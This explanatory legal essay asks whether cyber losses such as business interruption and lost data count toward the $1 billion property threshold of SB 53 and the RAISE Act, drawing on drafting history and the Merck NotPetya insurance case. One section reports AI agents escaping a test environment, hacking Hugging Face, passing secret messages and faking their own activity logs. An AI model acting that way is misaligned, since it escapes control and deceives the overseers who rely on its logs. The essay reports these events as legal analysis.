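# Do business interruption and data loss count as property damage under the AI catastrophic-harm thresholds of SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

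## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act say about property damage, and what depends on it?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the companies that train these models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report certain serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating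 evidence about AI risks that later policy can use, and names New York and Illinois as states that have followed California's lead.

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Few people would dispute that a factory explosion damages property, but the victims of a cyberattack mostly lose data, working time, ransom money and sales. Neither legislature specified which of those losses count toward the $1 billion.

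### The definition, part by part

The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added, and in section 1420(3) of New York's General Business Law, as enacted by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The two texts match except for numbering and punctuation.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, so the model need not be the only cause. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

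The harm is large enough to meet the threshold if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if there is more than one billion dollars "in damage to, or loss of, property".

The harm must also arise from "a single incident", a term that neither law defines. Suppose an AI agent uses one software flaw to break into 300 companies over a weekend. If that is one incident, all 300 companies' losses count toward one total. Otherwise, each company's losses have to pass a billion dollars separately, and probably none will.

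Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

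The enacted text requires the harm and the conduct together, which is easy to miss in a summary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an early explainer, lists the casualty and dollar figures as one item and each kind of conduct as another, as if any one item were enough. The joint requirement matters for cybercrime. If a gang closely directs a model through a ransomware attack, the attack probably falls outside the definition however large the losses, because humans supervised it. The same attack by an agent acting alone falls inside if the losses are large enough.

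Both laws exclude three sources of risk: information from a model that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by the model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Two provisions bear on what the billion dollars may include. The first defines property as "tangible or intangible property" (section 22757.11(l) in California, section 1420(13) in New York). Tangible property is property one can touch, such as a server or a warehouse. Patents and bank balances are intangible. The definition establishes that property can be intangible, but because it is circular, it gives no test for whether a particular thing, such as a customer database or a week's expected sales, is property. Neither law defines "damage" or "loss".

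The second provision excludes lost equity value. A fall in the value of ownership stakes, such as shares, does not count as damage to or loss of property. California's rule is separate from the definitions, in section 22757.16 at the end of the chapter, and the legislature repeated it for the whistleblower rules in section 1107.2 of the Labor Code. New York's version is section 1423. If news of an attack reduces a company's market value by $3 billion, none of that loss counts. Lost equity value is the only kind of financial loss that either law mentions by name, and people can draw opposite conclusions from its exclusion about whether other financial losses count.

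Summaries of the laws tend to blur the wording of the property threshold. A committee analysis from the California Assembly shortened it to "$1 billion in damage", Fortune (2026) to "$1 billion in property damage", and the Future of Privacy Forum to "$1 billion in damages". In law, "damages" means the money a court awards, which can include lost profits, while "property damage" brings to mind a burnt building. A reader who starts from one of these paraphrases has assumed part of the answer without noticing.

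### The duties that use the definition

The laws apply to "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun to train a frontier model. They place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or sanction | California, since January 1, 2026 | New York, from January 1, 2027 |
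|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Large developers |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Same |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers, within 15 days | All frontier developers, within 72 hours |
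| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous internal channel | No such section |
| Civil penalties, against large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

All frontier developers must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The property damage threshold matters even before any harm occurs. A framework is defined as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so whatever falls outside "catastrophic" may also fall outside the framework. Suppose a model could halt a payment network for two days without erasing any records. A developer who counts lost income as lost property would have to assess that scenario, while one who doesn't could decide that the model poses no catastrophic risk of that kind and leave the scenario out. The developer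 makes this decision first because, according to the Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

A developer must then follow what it writes in its framework. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. In its reply, OpenAI focused on how the group had read the framework's wording.

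California's whistleblower chapter also uses the phrase "damage to, or loss of, property", but with no dollar minimum. Under section 1107(c)(1) of the Labor Code, a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its outputs) that results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. A property loss of a few thousand dollars could therefore be enough. The definition also affects who is protected, because a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that this leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and many ordinary staff.

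The chapter protects qualifying employees only when they disclose a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A very large but purely financial loss might meet the dollar threshold for property damage, but an employee who foresees it could still have trouble showing a danger to health or safety.

These provisions do not make a developer liable to the people its model harms. The main civil penalties in both laws are for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. A developer that met these duties would owe none of those penalties even if its model destroyed $5 billion worth of property. New York's law expressly creates no private right of action, so victims cannot sue under it. In California,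 only the Attorney General can recover the penalties, and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) concludes that private parties other than whistleblowers cannot sue over noncompliance.

Both statutes leave other laws in place, and victims and prosecutors can still use them. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and impose civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

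### When nobody gets hurt

The attack behind that lawsuit shows how much depends on the property damage figure after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it meant to be sealed. Agents built on those models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Did OpenAI have to report this to California as a critical safety incident?

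Both laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model each count if they result in death or bodily injury. Another kind is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The last occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

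If an attack on computers kills or injures no one, the two bodily-injury categories don't apply, and neither does the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. The attack can then be a reportable harm only if it passes the property-damage threshold. Otherwise, the developer has to report it only if there was deception.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied both laws to the Hugging Face breach and doubted that either law's reporting duty would clearly cover such an event. They set aside the three categories that require actual harm and found every element of the deception category open to argument. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every means available to finish their task. The test was meant to draw out hacking ability, and probably not deception of this sort. They thought increased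 catastrophic risk was the hardest element to meet, because an incident with limited monetary harm and no injuries is far from mass casualties or a billion dollars in property damage.

Deception is a separate ground for a report, but it still requires an increased catastrophic risk. For an attack that threatens no lives, catastrophic risk means a risk of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A narrow reading of property loss therefore makes both grounds harder to meet.

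State officials reached a similar conclusion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the California reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke before the research nonprofit METR published its findings late that month. METR's investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception look stronger than it did at the hearing. These findings don't show any additional property damage, and the breach does not seem to have come near the property damage threshold.

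OpenAI has since asked for a wider law. Its proposal, as described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Under that kind of test, an intrusion would count without anyone having to calculate the losses.

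### What a cyberattack costs its victims

The existing laws are difficult to apply to an attack that causes large financial losses but very little physical damage. These losses come in four main types.

*Destroyed data.* An agent erases a manufacturer's design files along with the backups, and engineers spend months recreating them.

A hospital group might shut off its scheduling system for a week while technicians check it for intruders. No records are lost, but the group cancels thousands of operations and loses the income from them. Insurers call this business interruption, meaning the income a business loses and the extra costs it bears while it cannot operate normally.

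*Ransom.* A shipping company pays $5 million for the key that unlocks its encrypted files.

*Disruption along the supply chain.* An intruder disables a seat maker's order system, and the car plant that buys its seats has to stop production. The plant's loss is contingent business interruption because the attack hit a supplier and left the plant's own computers untouched.

One attack can easily cause all four kinds of loss, and whether the developer has a harm to report may then depend on which kinds count as property damage. In an invented example, an attack causes $1.6 billion in losses: $200 million to restore data and machines, $700 million in income lost by the attacked companies, $50 million in ransom, and $650 million in losses among their customers and suppliers. If only restoration counts, the total is $200 million. Adding the attacked companies' lost income brings it to $900 million,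 and adding the ransom brings it to $950 million, still below the $1 billion threshold for property damage. The total passes the threshold only if the losses of customers and suppliers also count.

### Why the case law comes from insurance

SB 53 is less than a year old and the RAISE Act is not yet in force, so courts have had little occasion to interpret their property-damage thresholds. But courts have spent decades interpreting very similar words in insurance policies, mostly because the victim of a cyberattack can seldom recover anything from the attacker, who may be anonymous, abroad or both, and turns to its insurer instead. If the insurer argues that lost data or lost income is not "loss of or damage to property", the victim has reason to sue, since the sum is large and the insurer can pay it.

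Three kinds of policy come up in these disputes, and a ruling on one does not carry over automatically to another.

A property policy typically covers "physical loss or damage" to the policyholder's own buildings, machines and stock. Many also cover business interruption, but usually only if physical loss or damage to property caused it. A fire clearly meets that condition, but if a hack halts business and leaves every machine in working order, the insurer can argue that the condition isn't met and refuse the whole claim.

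A liability policy covers what the policyholder owes to other people. In these policies, "property damage" generally means harm to someone else's tangible property, often including the loss of its use, and many current policies exclude electronic data. A software company whose faulty update shuts down a client's factory would seek coverage under this kind of policy, or under a separate one for professional errors.

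Cyber policies usually don't require physical damage. They list the costs they cover, commonly data restoration, income lost during an outage, ransom, and breach investigation, so courts reading them rarely have to decide whether those losses are property damage. The useful rulings for SB 53 and the RAISE Act are therefore mainly rulings on property and liability policies.

Even those rulings need to be read with care, because the policies often contain the words "physical" or "tangible", whereas the two statutes leave out "physical" and expressly include intangible property. A decision that data is not *tangible* property therefore settles little under SB 53, but a decision that lost income is a consequence of property damage rather than a form of it is more relevant, because that distinction does not depend on whether the property is physical. Courts also tend to resolve unclear policy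 wording against the insurer that drafted it, a rule with no counterpart for statutes. California's legislature did, however, instruct courts to construe SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes".

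## How could "damage to, or loss of, property" be read?

The wording that California and New York share can be read in at least three ways. The *narrow reading* counts only harm to, or loss of, something that someone owns, whether tangible or intangible, measured by its value or the cost of restoring it. The *middle reading* adds the owner's resulting financial losses, such as income lost while the owner restores its systems. The *broad reading* counts every financial loss the incident causes to anyone, except lost equity value.

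Suppose an AI agent, acting with no human supervision, breaks into an airline's computers and scrambles its booking database. The airline spends $300 million rebuilding the database and the systems attached to it, and loses $900 million in fares in the meantime. Hotels and tour operators, whose own computers are undamaged, lose another $400 million. The property damage is $300 million on the narrow reading, $1.2 billion on the middle reading and $1.6 billion on the broad one.

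If the agent instead locked the airline's staff out of the database for just as long but altered nothing in it, the narrow total would be zero, because the airline would have nothing to rebuild. The broad total would still be $1.3 billion. The middle total would include the lost fares only if being shut out of an intact system is itself a harm to property. Otherwise the fares would not follow from any property damage, and the total would be zero. Anyone who adopts the middle reading therefore has to decide what counts as harm to property before deciding which consequences to add.

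### Why intangible property has to count

Both laws define property to include intangible property, so a developer can't argue that a database or a bank balance falls outside the law merely because nobody can touch it. A stricter reading that counts only physical things would be simpler than the readings above and would match the everyday sense of "property damage". But it would leave the words "or intangible" in both definitions with no effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

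The phrase covers "loss of" property as well as "damage to" it, and people can lose intangible things, as when a thief empties a bank account. This weakens the argument a developer might still make that "damage" implies something physical, which would exclude intangible property such as patents.

The argument for a physical limit is a little stronger in California's whistleblower chapter, which is in the Labor Code. The definition of property is in the main chapter, in the Business and Professions Code, and applies only "for purposes of this chapter". For the whistleblower chapter, the California Legislature borrowed the main chapter's definitions of "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not its definition of property. It probably didn't mean to leave out intangible property, though, because it repeated the equity exclusion in the Labor Code. Shares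 are intangible, so a chapter that covered only physical things would not need to exclude them.

The limits of intangible property are harder to define. A supporter of the broad reading could argue that the airline's goodwill (its customer relationships and reputation) and its contracts with travel agents are intangible property, and that the $900 million in lost fares is damage to them. But if every expected sale is property, nearly every financial loss is a property loss, and the word "property" hardly limits anything. A legislature that wanted that result could have written "$1 billion in losses".

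A more careful version of the argument is that money is property, so anyone who ends up with less money has lost property. This works for money that the victim had and then lost, but less well for money that never arrived, because in ordinary English you can't lose property you never had. An airline that pays a thief $5 million had the $5 million beforehand, whereas an airline that sells no tickets for a week never had the fares. Awkwardly, this distinction would count only some of the losses from business interruption. Overtime pay and the rent on replacement computers would count because they come out of money the airline already had, but lost fares would not.

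### From "rights in money" to "property"

The text of the two laws does not settle which reading is right. When a statute has more than one reasonable meaning, courts commonly look at how the wording developed and what problem the legislature was addressing. They also use canons of interpretation, which are general presumptions about how legislatures write, but in a close case these often support different readings.

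SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, lists the harms for which SB 1047 would have penalized developers. They include death or bodily harm, damage to property, and, as a separate item, "theft or misappropriation of property". In SB 53, the words "or loss of" appear to cover theft and misappropriation, since the owner of stolen property has lost it even if it is undamaged.

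An earlier version of SB 53 used different wording. In the July 8 version, described in the committee's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, a catastrophic risk was a risk of contributing to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion "in damage to rights in money or property". New York's original RAISE Act used nearly the same phrase. The New York State Senate's text of that bill defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars "of damages to rights in money or property".

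The committee attached amendments to the California threshold to its July analysis. They cut the casualty figure from 100 to 50, replaced "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property", and defined property as tangible or intangible. The July 8 version had not defined property. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a bill tracker, shows that the Assembly amended the bill on July 17, the day after the committee voted.

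By September, the legislature had narrowed other parts of the bill but kept the committee's property wording. The July definition covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final one covers only a single incident. In July it was enough for a model to be capable of assisting in a cyberattack, but the final law requires an attack with no meaningful human oversight. The legislature also added the equity exclusion in this later round.

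New York then adopted California's threshold, definition of property and equity exclusion through a 2026 State Senate bill that repealed and replaced the entire article created by the original RAISE Act.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 on July 8, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
| SB 53 after the July amendments, and as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
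| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property |
| RAISE Act as replaced in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |

Illinois was the third state to use the phrase. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 has the same casualty figure, dollar figure and property wording as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also describes it as consistent with them. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's. Courts in one state would not have to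 follow another state's ruling, but the first ruling on the phrase would be hard for the others to ignore.

### What the deletion shows

Supporters of a narrower reading can point to the drafting history, because legislators removed a reference to money from the text. Courts often presume that a legislature that changes its wording means to change the law, so financial losses that counted under the July 8 version may not count under the July 17 version.

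The same amendments added intangible property, which weakens this argument. A bank balance is both a right to be paid money by the bank and intangible property. The legislature may have dropped the separate mention of "rights in money" because the new definition covered them. The added words "or loss of" also make the new text wider in one respect, because they clearly cover property that someone takes without damaging it.

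The committee described the changes as "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". That label is weak evidence that the new property wording covered the same losses as the old, because the committee also applied it to the cut from 100 casualties to 50, which was a substantive change.

The committee's September analysis uses the new wording in its summary of the bill, but fifteen pages later its commentary describes the threshold as more than $1 billion "in damage to rights in money or property", wording the legislature had deleted two months earlier. This passage probably comes from an older draft, because it also refers to a "large developer" and a "foundation model", terms that the September bill had replaced in this definition with "frontier developer" and "frontier model". The passage is therefore weak evidence that the committee saw no difference between the two phrases.

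The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), which senators had before their final vote, shortens the threshold to "$1 billion in damage", as the Assembly analysis does. It also leaves out serious injuries, so the wording is plainly shorthand and doesn't show that senators thought they were voting for a threshold that covered every kind of damage.

The argument that the deletion narrowed the law also assumes that the old phrase was broad, which isn't clear. The phrase referred to damage to *rights* in money or property. A company has a right to the money in its account and to payment of its unpaid invoices, but not to next week's customers. On a strict reading, the airline's lost fares might not have counted under the July 8 text either. The old text is therefore better evidence about stolen funds and unpaid debts than about business interruption.

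In New York, the change of wording is even weaker evidence. The original act was stricter and, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature replaced that whole scheme with one modeled on California's, so it may never have considered "rights in money" separately. The original text also used "damages" where the new one has "damage", but the plural was probably just loose drafting. A lawyer could build an argument on it, since a court's award of damages can include lost profits, but courts award damages *for* an injury, and the old text referred to damages *to* rights.

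### What the equity exclusion implies

The exclusion of lost equity value seems at first to support the broad reading. Under one canon, courts presume that a legislature doesn't use pointless words, and this exclusion would be pointless if no financial loss counted. Under another, a legislature that lists an exception usually means to leave everything outside it covered. Together, these canons suggest that lost income counts, because the legislature excluded lost share value and said nothing about income.

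The exclusion of equity fits the narrow reading well, because a share is itself property. Once the July amendments defined property to include intangible property, a shareholder could argue that a fall in the share price was damage to her property, measured by its value. That loss would count even on the narrow reading, and a large company's market value can fall by more than a billion dollars on a day of bad news. The exclusion keeps such losses from counting. The timing also fits, since the legislature added intangible property in July and excluded equity later.

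Legislators may instead have added the exclusion out of caution, as they often add a sentence to rule out an argument they already think is wrong. The committee's September analysis gives some support to both explanations. It says the amendment "clarifies" that lost equity value does not count, which suggests that it never did. But it also lists the exclusion among the exemptions that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, which suggests that lost equity value might otherwise have counted.

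The exclusion supports the argument that property can be damaged without being altered. When a share price falls, the owner still has the same share, with the same votes and the same claim to dividends. If the drafters worried that this might count as damage, they must have thought that a loss of value alone could, at least arguably, be damage to property.

It would be risky to push this point much further. The exclusion mentions only equity, but an attack on a bank could also lower the price of its bonds, which are debt. If every loss outside the exclusion counts, a $1 billion fall in the price of those bonds would be property damage, while a $50 billion fall in the price of the bank's shares would not. It is hard to believe that anyone intended that. The exclusion is compatible with all three readings, and its main effect is to remove the largest and most volatile number from the calculation.

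### Cyberattacks next to mass death

The purpose of the laws is another argument for counting more than repair costs. Both definitions name cyberattacks, and California's legislative findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" first among their examples of catastrophic risk, though New York's parallel finding gives no examples. If the cost of a cyberattack is mostly lost income, a law that excludes lost income would seldom apply to the attacks it names.

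But the legislatures may have wanted cyberattacks to meet the threshold only rarely, since they were defining catastrophe and most cyberattacks aren't catastrophes. The mention of cyberattacks still has a purpose on the narrow reading. An attack that shuts down a hospital network or a water system could kill or injure more than 50 people, which would meet the threshold whatever the dollar figure. An AI agent that stole $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange would also meet it, provided that cryptocurrency is intangible property, because the owners would have lost the property itself.

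The purpose argument does show that an extremely narrow reading would fit poorly. If stolen funds and erased data didn't count either, a cyberattack that hurt nobody could hardly ever meet the threshold, and the dollar figure would have almost no role in one of the main kinds of incident the legislatures had in mind.

California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally somewhat supports the broader reading. A developer could reply that the law's purposes are mainly about safety. According to the findings, incident reports should keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a week without ticket sales is not obviously such a risk. The developer could also argue that it needs fair warning of what it has to report, because it faces penalties for failing to report.

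Developers can also argue from the words around the property threshold. Courts presume that a word takes some of its meaning from the words near it, which here include the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, weapons of mass destruction, and murder. Read alongside these, "damage to, or loss of, property" suggests physical destruction, such as a flattened city or a ruined power station, rather than an airline's lost revenue.

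But the neighboring terms also include extortion and "theft by false pretense", meaning theft by lying to the victim. These crimes usually cost people money without physically damaging their property. The July 8 version already named extortion and theft, before the committee added murder and assault by name. The legislature also joined the two thresholds with "or", so the property loss doesn't have to resemble mass death. A billion-dollar loss may count as catastrophic because of its size alone.

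The references to theft and extortion suggest that the legislature had in mind money that its owner had and lost. They are much weaker evidence that it meant to include sales that a victim never makes, and almost no evidence that it meant to include the losses of hotels near an airport.

### The same phrase without the billion dollars

The most direct evidence against the broad reading is in California's whistleblower chapter. Under that chapter, unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident if it causes property damage or loss of any size. Courts presume that a phrase has the same meaning throughout an act, so a good interpretation should make sense both with and without the billion-dollar threshold.

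The broad reading does poorly on this test. Suppose an intruder opens a file of model weights, copies nothing and leaves. The developer will still spend money to find out what happened. If every financial loss counts as damage to or loss of property, that expense alone makes this intrusion, and practically any other the developer discovers, a critical safety incident. The legislature would then have gained nothing by requiring a harmful result. The narrow reading gives the requirement a purpose, because someone must have damaged or taken something that somebody owns.

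One could answer that a whistleblower law should be generous and that the two chapters serve different purposes. Copying weights may also itself be a loss of intangible property. If so, when an intruder copies weights, the requirement would exclude little even on the narrow reading. But the category also covers access and modification, so the narrow reading would still exclude some incidents that the broad reading includes.

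Under the July draft of the main chapter, a loss of control over a model was a critical safety incident if it caused death, bodily injury or property damage of any amount. The September version kept death and bodily injury but removed property damage. The legislature was evidently willing to let some harm to property go unreported, which makes it harder to argue that it wanted to hear about every costly failure. The change does not show what "property" covers where the word remains.

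### Borrowing a definition from elsewhere in state law

Neither law defines "damage" or "loss", so a court might look to definitions in other state statutes. How much a definition helps depends on what it is about.

A definition that lists money as a kind of property would strengthen the case for counting stolen funds. It would do little to support counting lost income, because the victim never had that money. A definition of *injury to property* as depriving owners of the benefit of what they own would support counting more kinds of loss. The airline locked out of an intact database has lost the benefit of it, so the lockout could be the harm that the middle reading requires. A statute that treated any reduction in a person's wealth as an injury to property would support the broad reading almost by itself.

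There are good reasons to be wary of such borrowing. General definitions of this sort are usually meant for sorting lawsuits, for example by deciding which deadline applies to a claim. A wide definition makes sense there because every claim has to fit some category. But a reporting threshold is meant to pick out a few extreme events, and a definition that wide could make an ordinary commercial loss count as part of a catastrophe.

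The wording may not match either, because "injury to property" can describe a wrong that someone suffers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act set a dollar threshold for "damage to, or loss of, property". A rule about when a person has a claim doesn't establish how a developer should calculate whether damage or loss reaches a billion dollars. When California's legislature wanted to use a definition from another code, it said so, as it did for "foundation model" in the whistleblower chapter, but it made no such reference for property, damage or loss.

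### What the billion dollars measures

The broad reading has the weakest support in the text. It requires "property" to mean little more than "money", and it leaves the whistleblower chapter's requirement of a harmful result with almost no effect. The choice between the narrow and middle readings is much closer and depends on what the dollar figure measures.

Both laws require more than one billion dollars "in" damage to, or loss of, property. A supporter of the narrow reading would argue that this figure therefore measures only the damage itself. On this reading, if an agent ruins a database that costs $300 million to rebuild, the damage is $300 million. The lost fares don't count because they result from the damage, and the legislatures didn't write "losses resulting from damage to property".

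A supporter of the middle reading would answer that people value property for its use. A booking database is valuable because it sells tickets, so an owner who has to do without it for two months loses more than what programmers charge to restore it. Neither law specifies repair costs or any other measure of damage, so both the narrow and the middle reading depend on a measure that isn't in the text.

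Anyone applying the middle reading also has to avoid counting the same money twice. Suppose an agent destroys the only copy of a mapping dataset that earned its owner $50 million a year and would have sold for $400 million. The sale price reflects the dataset's future earnings, so if the owner claims $400 million plus ten years of lost income, most of that income is counted twice. A temporary outage largely avoids this problem, because the owner gets the dataset back and loses only the earnings from the weeks in between. The middle reading is therefore easiest to apply when the victim can restore the property. When the victim can't, the property's value already includes much of the lost income, so the narrow and middle readings produce closer totals.

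## What did the Merck and Mondelez cases decide?

Merck, a drug company, and Mondelez, a snack company, both lost thousands of computers to the same malicious software in June 2017. Both sued when their property insurers refused to pay. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, enough to pass a billion-dollar property threshold if they all counted as property damage. No court in either case had to decide whether lost data or lost income is property damage, because the policies already covered both. The two sides argued mainly about whether the attack was an act of war.

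### How NotPetya reached Merck

The attackers got into Merck through M.E. Doc, an accounting program that Merck and other companies doing business in Ukraine used to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the main ruling in the case, quotes Merck's own investigation of the attack. According to that investigation, the attackers gained access to M.E. Doc's source code and update system before April 14, 2017, and hid back doors, or secret ways in, inside the updates. A Merck server in Ukraine that automatically checked for new versions received these updates. The attackers could then send instructions to infected systems and disguise the traffic as routine update checks.

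On June 27, the NotPetya malware spread through Merck's global network. It infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. It left the machines inoperable and encrypted files that most users could not recover. It displayed an offer to sell the decryption key, and some victims paid, but The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* describes it as a destructive attack disguised as ransomware. Merck said production facilities went offline and the attack disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales. The malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, and reportedly did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide.

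*NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (2023), a news account of the argument on appeal, attributes the $1.4 billion figure to Merck's lawsuit. The appellate opinion does not mention that figure or divide Merck's losses into repairs and lost income. It gives $699,475,000 as the amount of insurance still in dispute. Merck had bought 26 policies that together covered up to $1.75 billion of losses above a $150 million deductible. Many of the insurers had settled by the time of the appeal, and the eight that remained had sold just under 40 percent of the coverage.

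### What Merck's insurers had agreed to pay for

Merck had all-risk policies, which cover every cause of physical loss or damage that they do not expressly exclude. Its policies also stated that physical loss or damage included "any destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data, coding, program or software". Without that sentence, an insurer could have argued that scrambled data is not a *physical* loss.

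Another clause, headed "Computer Systems—Non Physical Damage", covered Merck's actual losses and extra expenses during an interruption if its data-processing equipment failed to operate. The failure had to result directly from a malicious act directed at Merck, but the clause did not require damage to the equipment or the data.

If an AI agent locked an airline's staff out of an intact booking database, the data clause might not apply, since nothing in the database would have changed. The downtime clause probably would apply, and the airline could then claim its lost fares without showing any harm to property. On the middle reading of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, the lost fares count only if the lockout is itself a harm to property.

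The appellate judges therefore addressed coverage in one sentence, writing that both clauses covered Merck's claim unless a specific exclusion applied. They did not sort the losses between the clauses or discuss whether an attack that came through Ukrainian accounting software was "directed at" Merck. According to *Lessons from Merck v. ACE*, a note on the trial ruling by the law firm Reed Smith, it was "undisputed" that the policies covered the destruction or corruption of data and software.

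A developer who favors a narrow reading might argue that the clauses show what people ordinarily mean by property damage, because nobody would write them if corrupted data and lost income obviously counted already. The insurers also offered the downtime cover "in addition to" the rest, which suggests that they saw lost income as separate from damage.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because both clauses address a problem created by the word "physical", which does not appear in the AI laws' property threshold. Parties who say that corrupted data counts as physical damage may only be trying to avoid a dispute over that word. The downtime clause is also headed "non physical damage", so a supporter of a wider reading could answer that the insurers were calling an outage a kind of damage, though a heading in a private contract is weak evidence for either side.

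Merck's policies "expressly cover cyber losses", according to Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck. The ruling is therefore of limited help to a company whose policy mentions only "physical loss or damage", or in reading a statute that mentions only "damage to, or loss of, property". Some commentators read more into the case than it can support. Masters (2022), in *Insurance in Times of War*, a lecture on war and cyber exclusions, quotes one who took the trial ruling as proof that "silent cyber" cover may exist, meaning cover for cyberattacks under traditional policies that were not written for them.

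### Why the war exclusion did not apply

The insurers refused to pay because of a war exclusion, which removed cover for losses caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, military forces, or an agent of either. The insurers' cyber consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia very likely carried out the attack. Merck disputed this, but neither court had to settle it, because both held that the exclusion did not apply regardless of who was responsible.

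The outcome depended heavily on the rules for reading insurance policies. In New Jersey, the policyholder must first show that its loss falls within the basic terms of the policy, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read clauses that grant cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, and they read ambiguous clauses in the policyholder's favor. The usual justification for this last rule, called *contra proferentem*, is that the insurer chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones. The judges also quoted an older decision's statement that experienced insurers should expect a narrow reading of their exclusions and set their premiums accordingly. But courts are not supposed to invent an ambiguity where the wording is clear.

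On appeal, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya and relied on "hostile". They argued that a government's action is hostile if it shows ill will or a desire to harm, which is one dictionary meaning. The judges held that the exclusion required military action. They thought that only the broadest meaning of "hostile" could cover NotPetya, which was an attack on a civilian software firm and its civilian customers, outside any armed conflict or military objective. Because courts read exclusions narrowly, the judges refused to apply that meaning.

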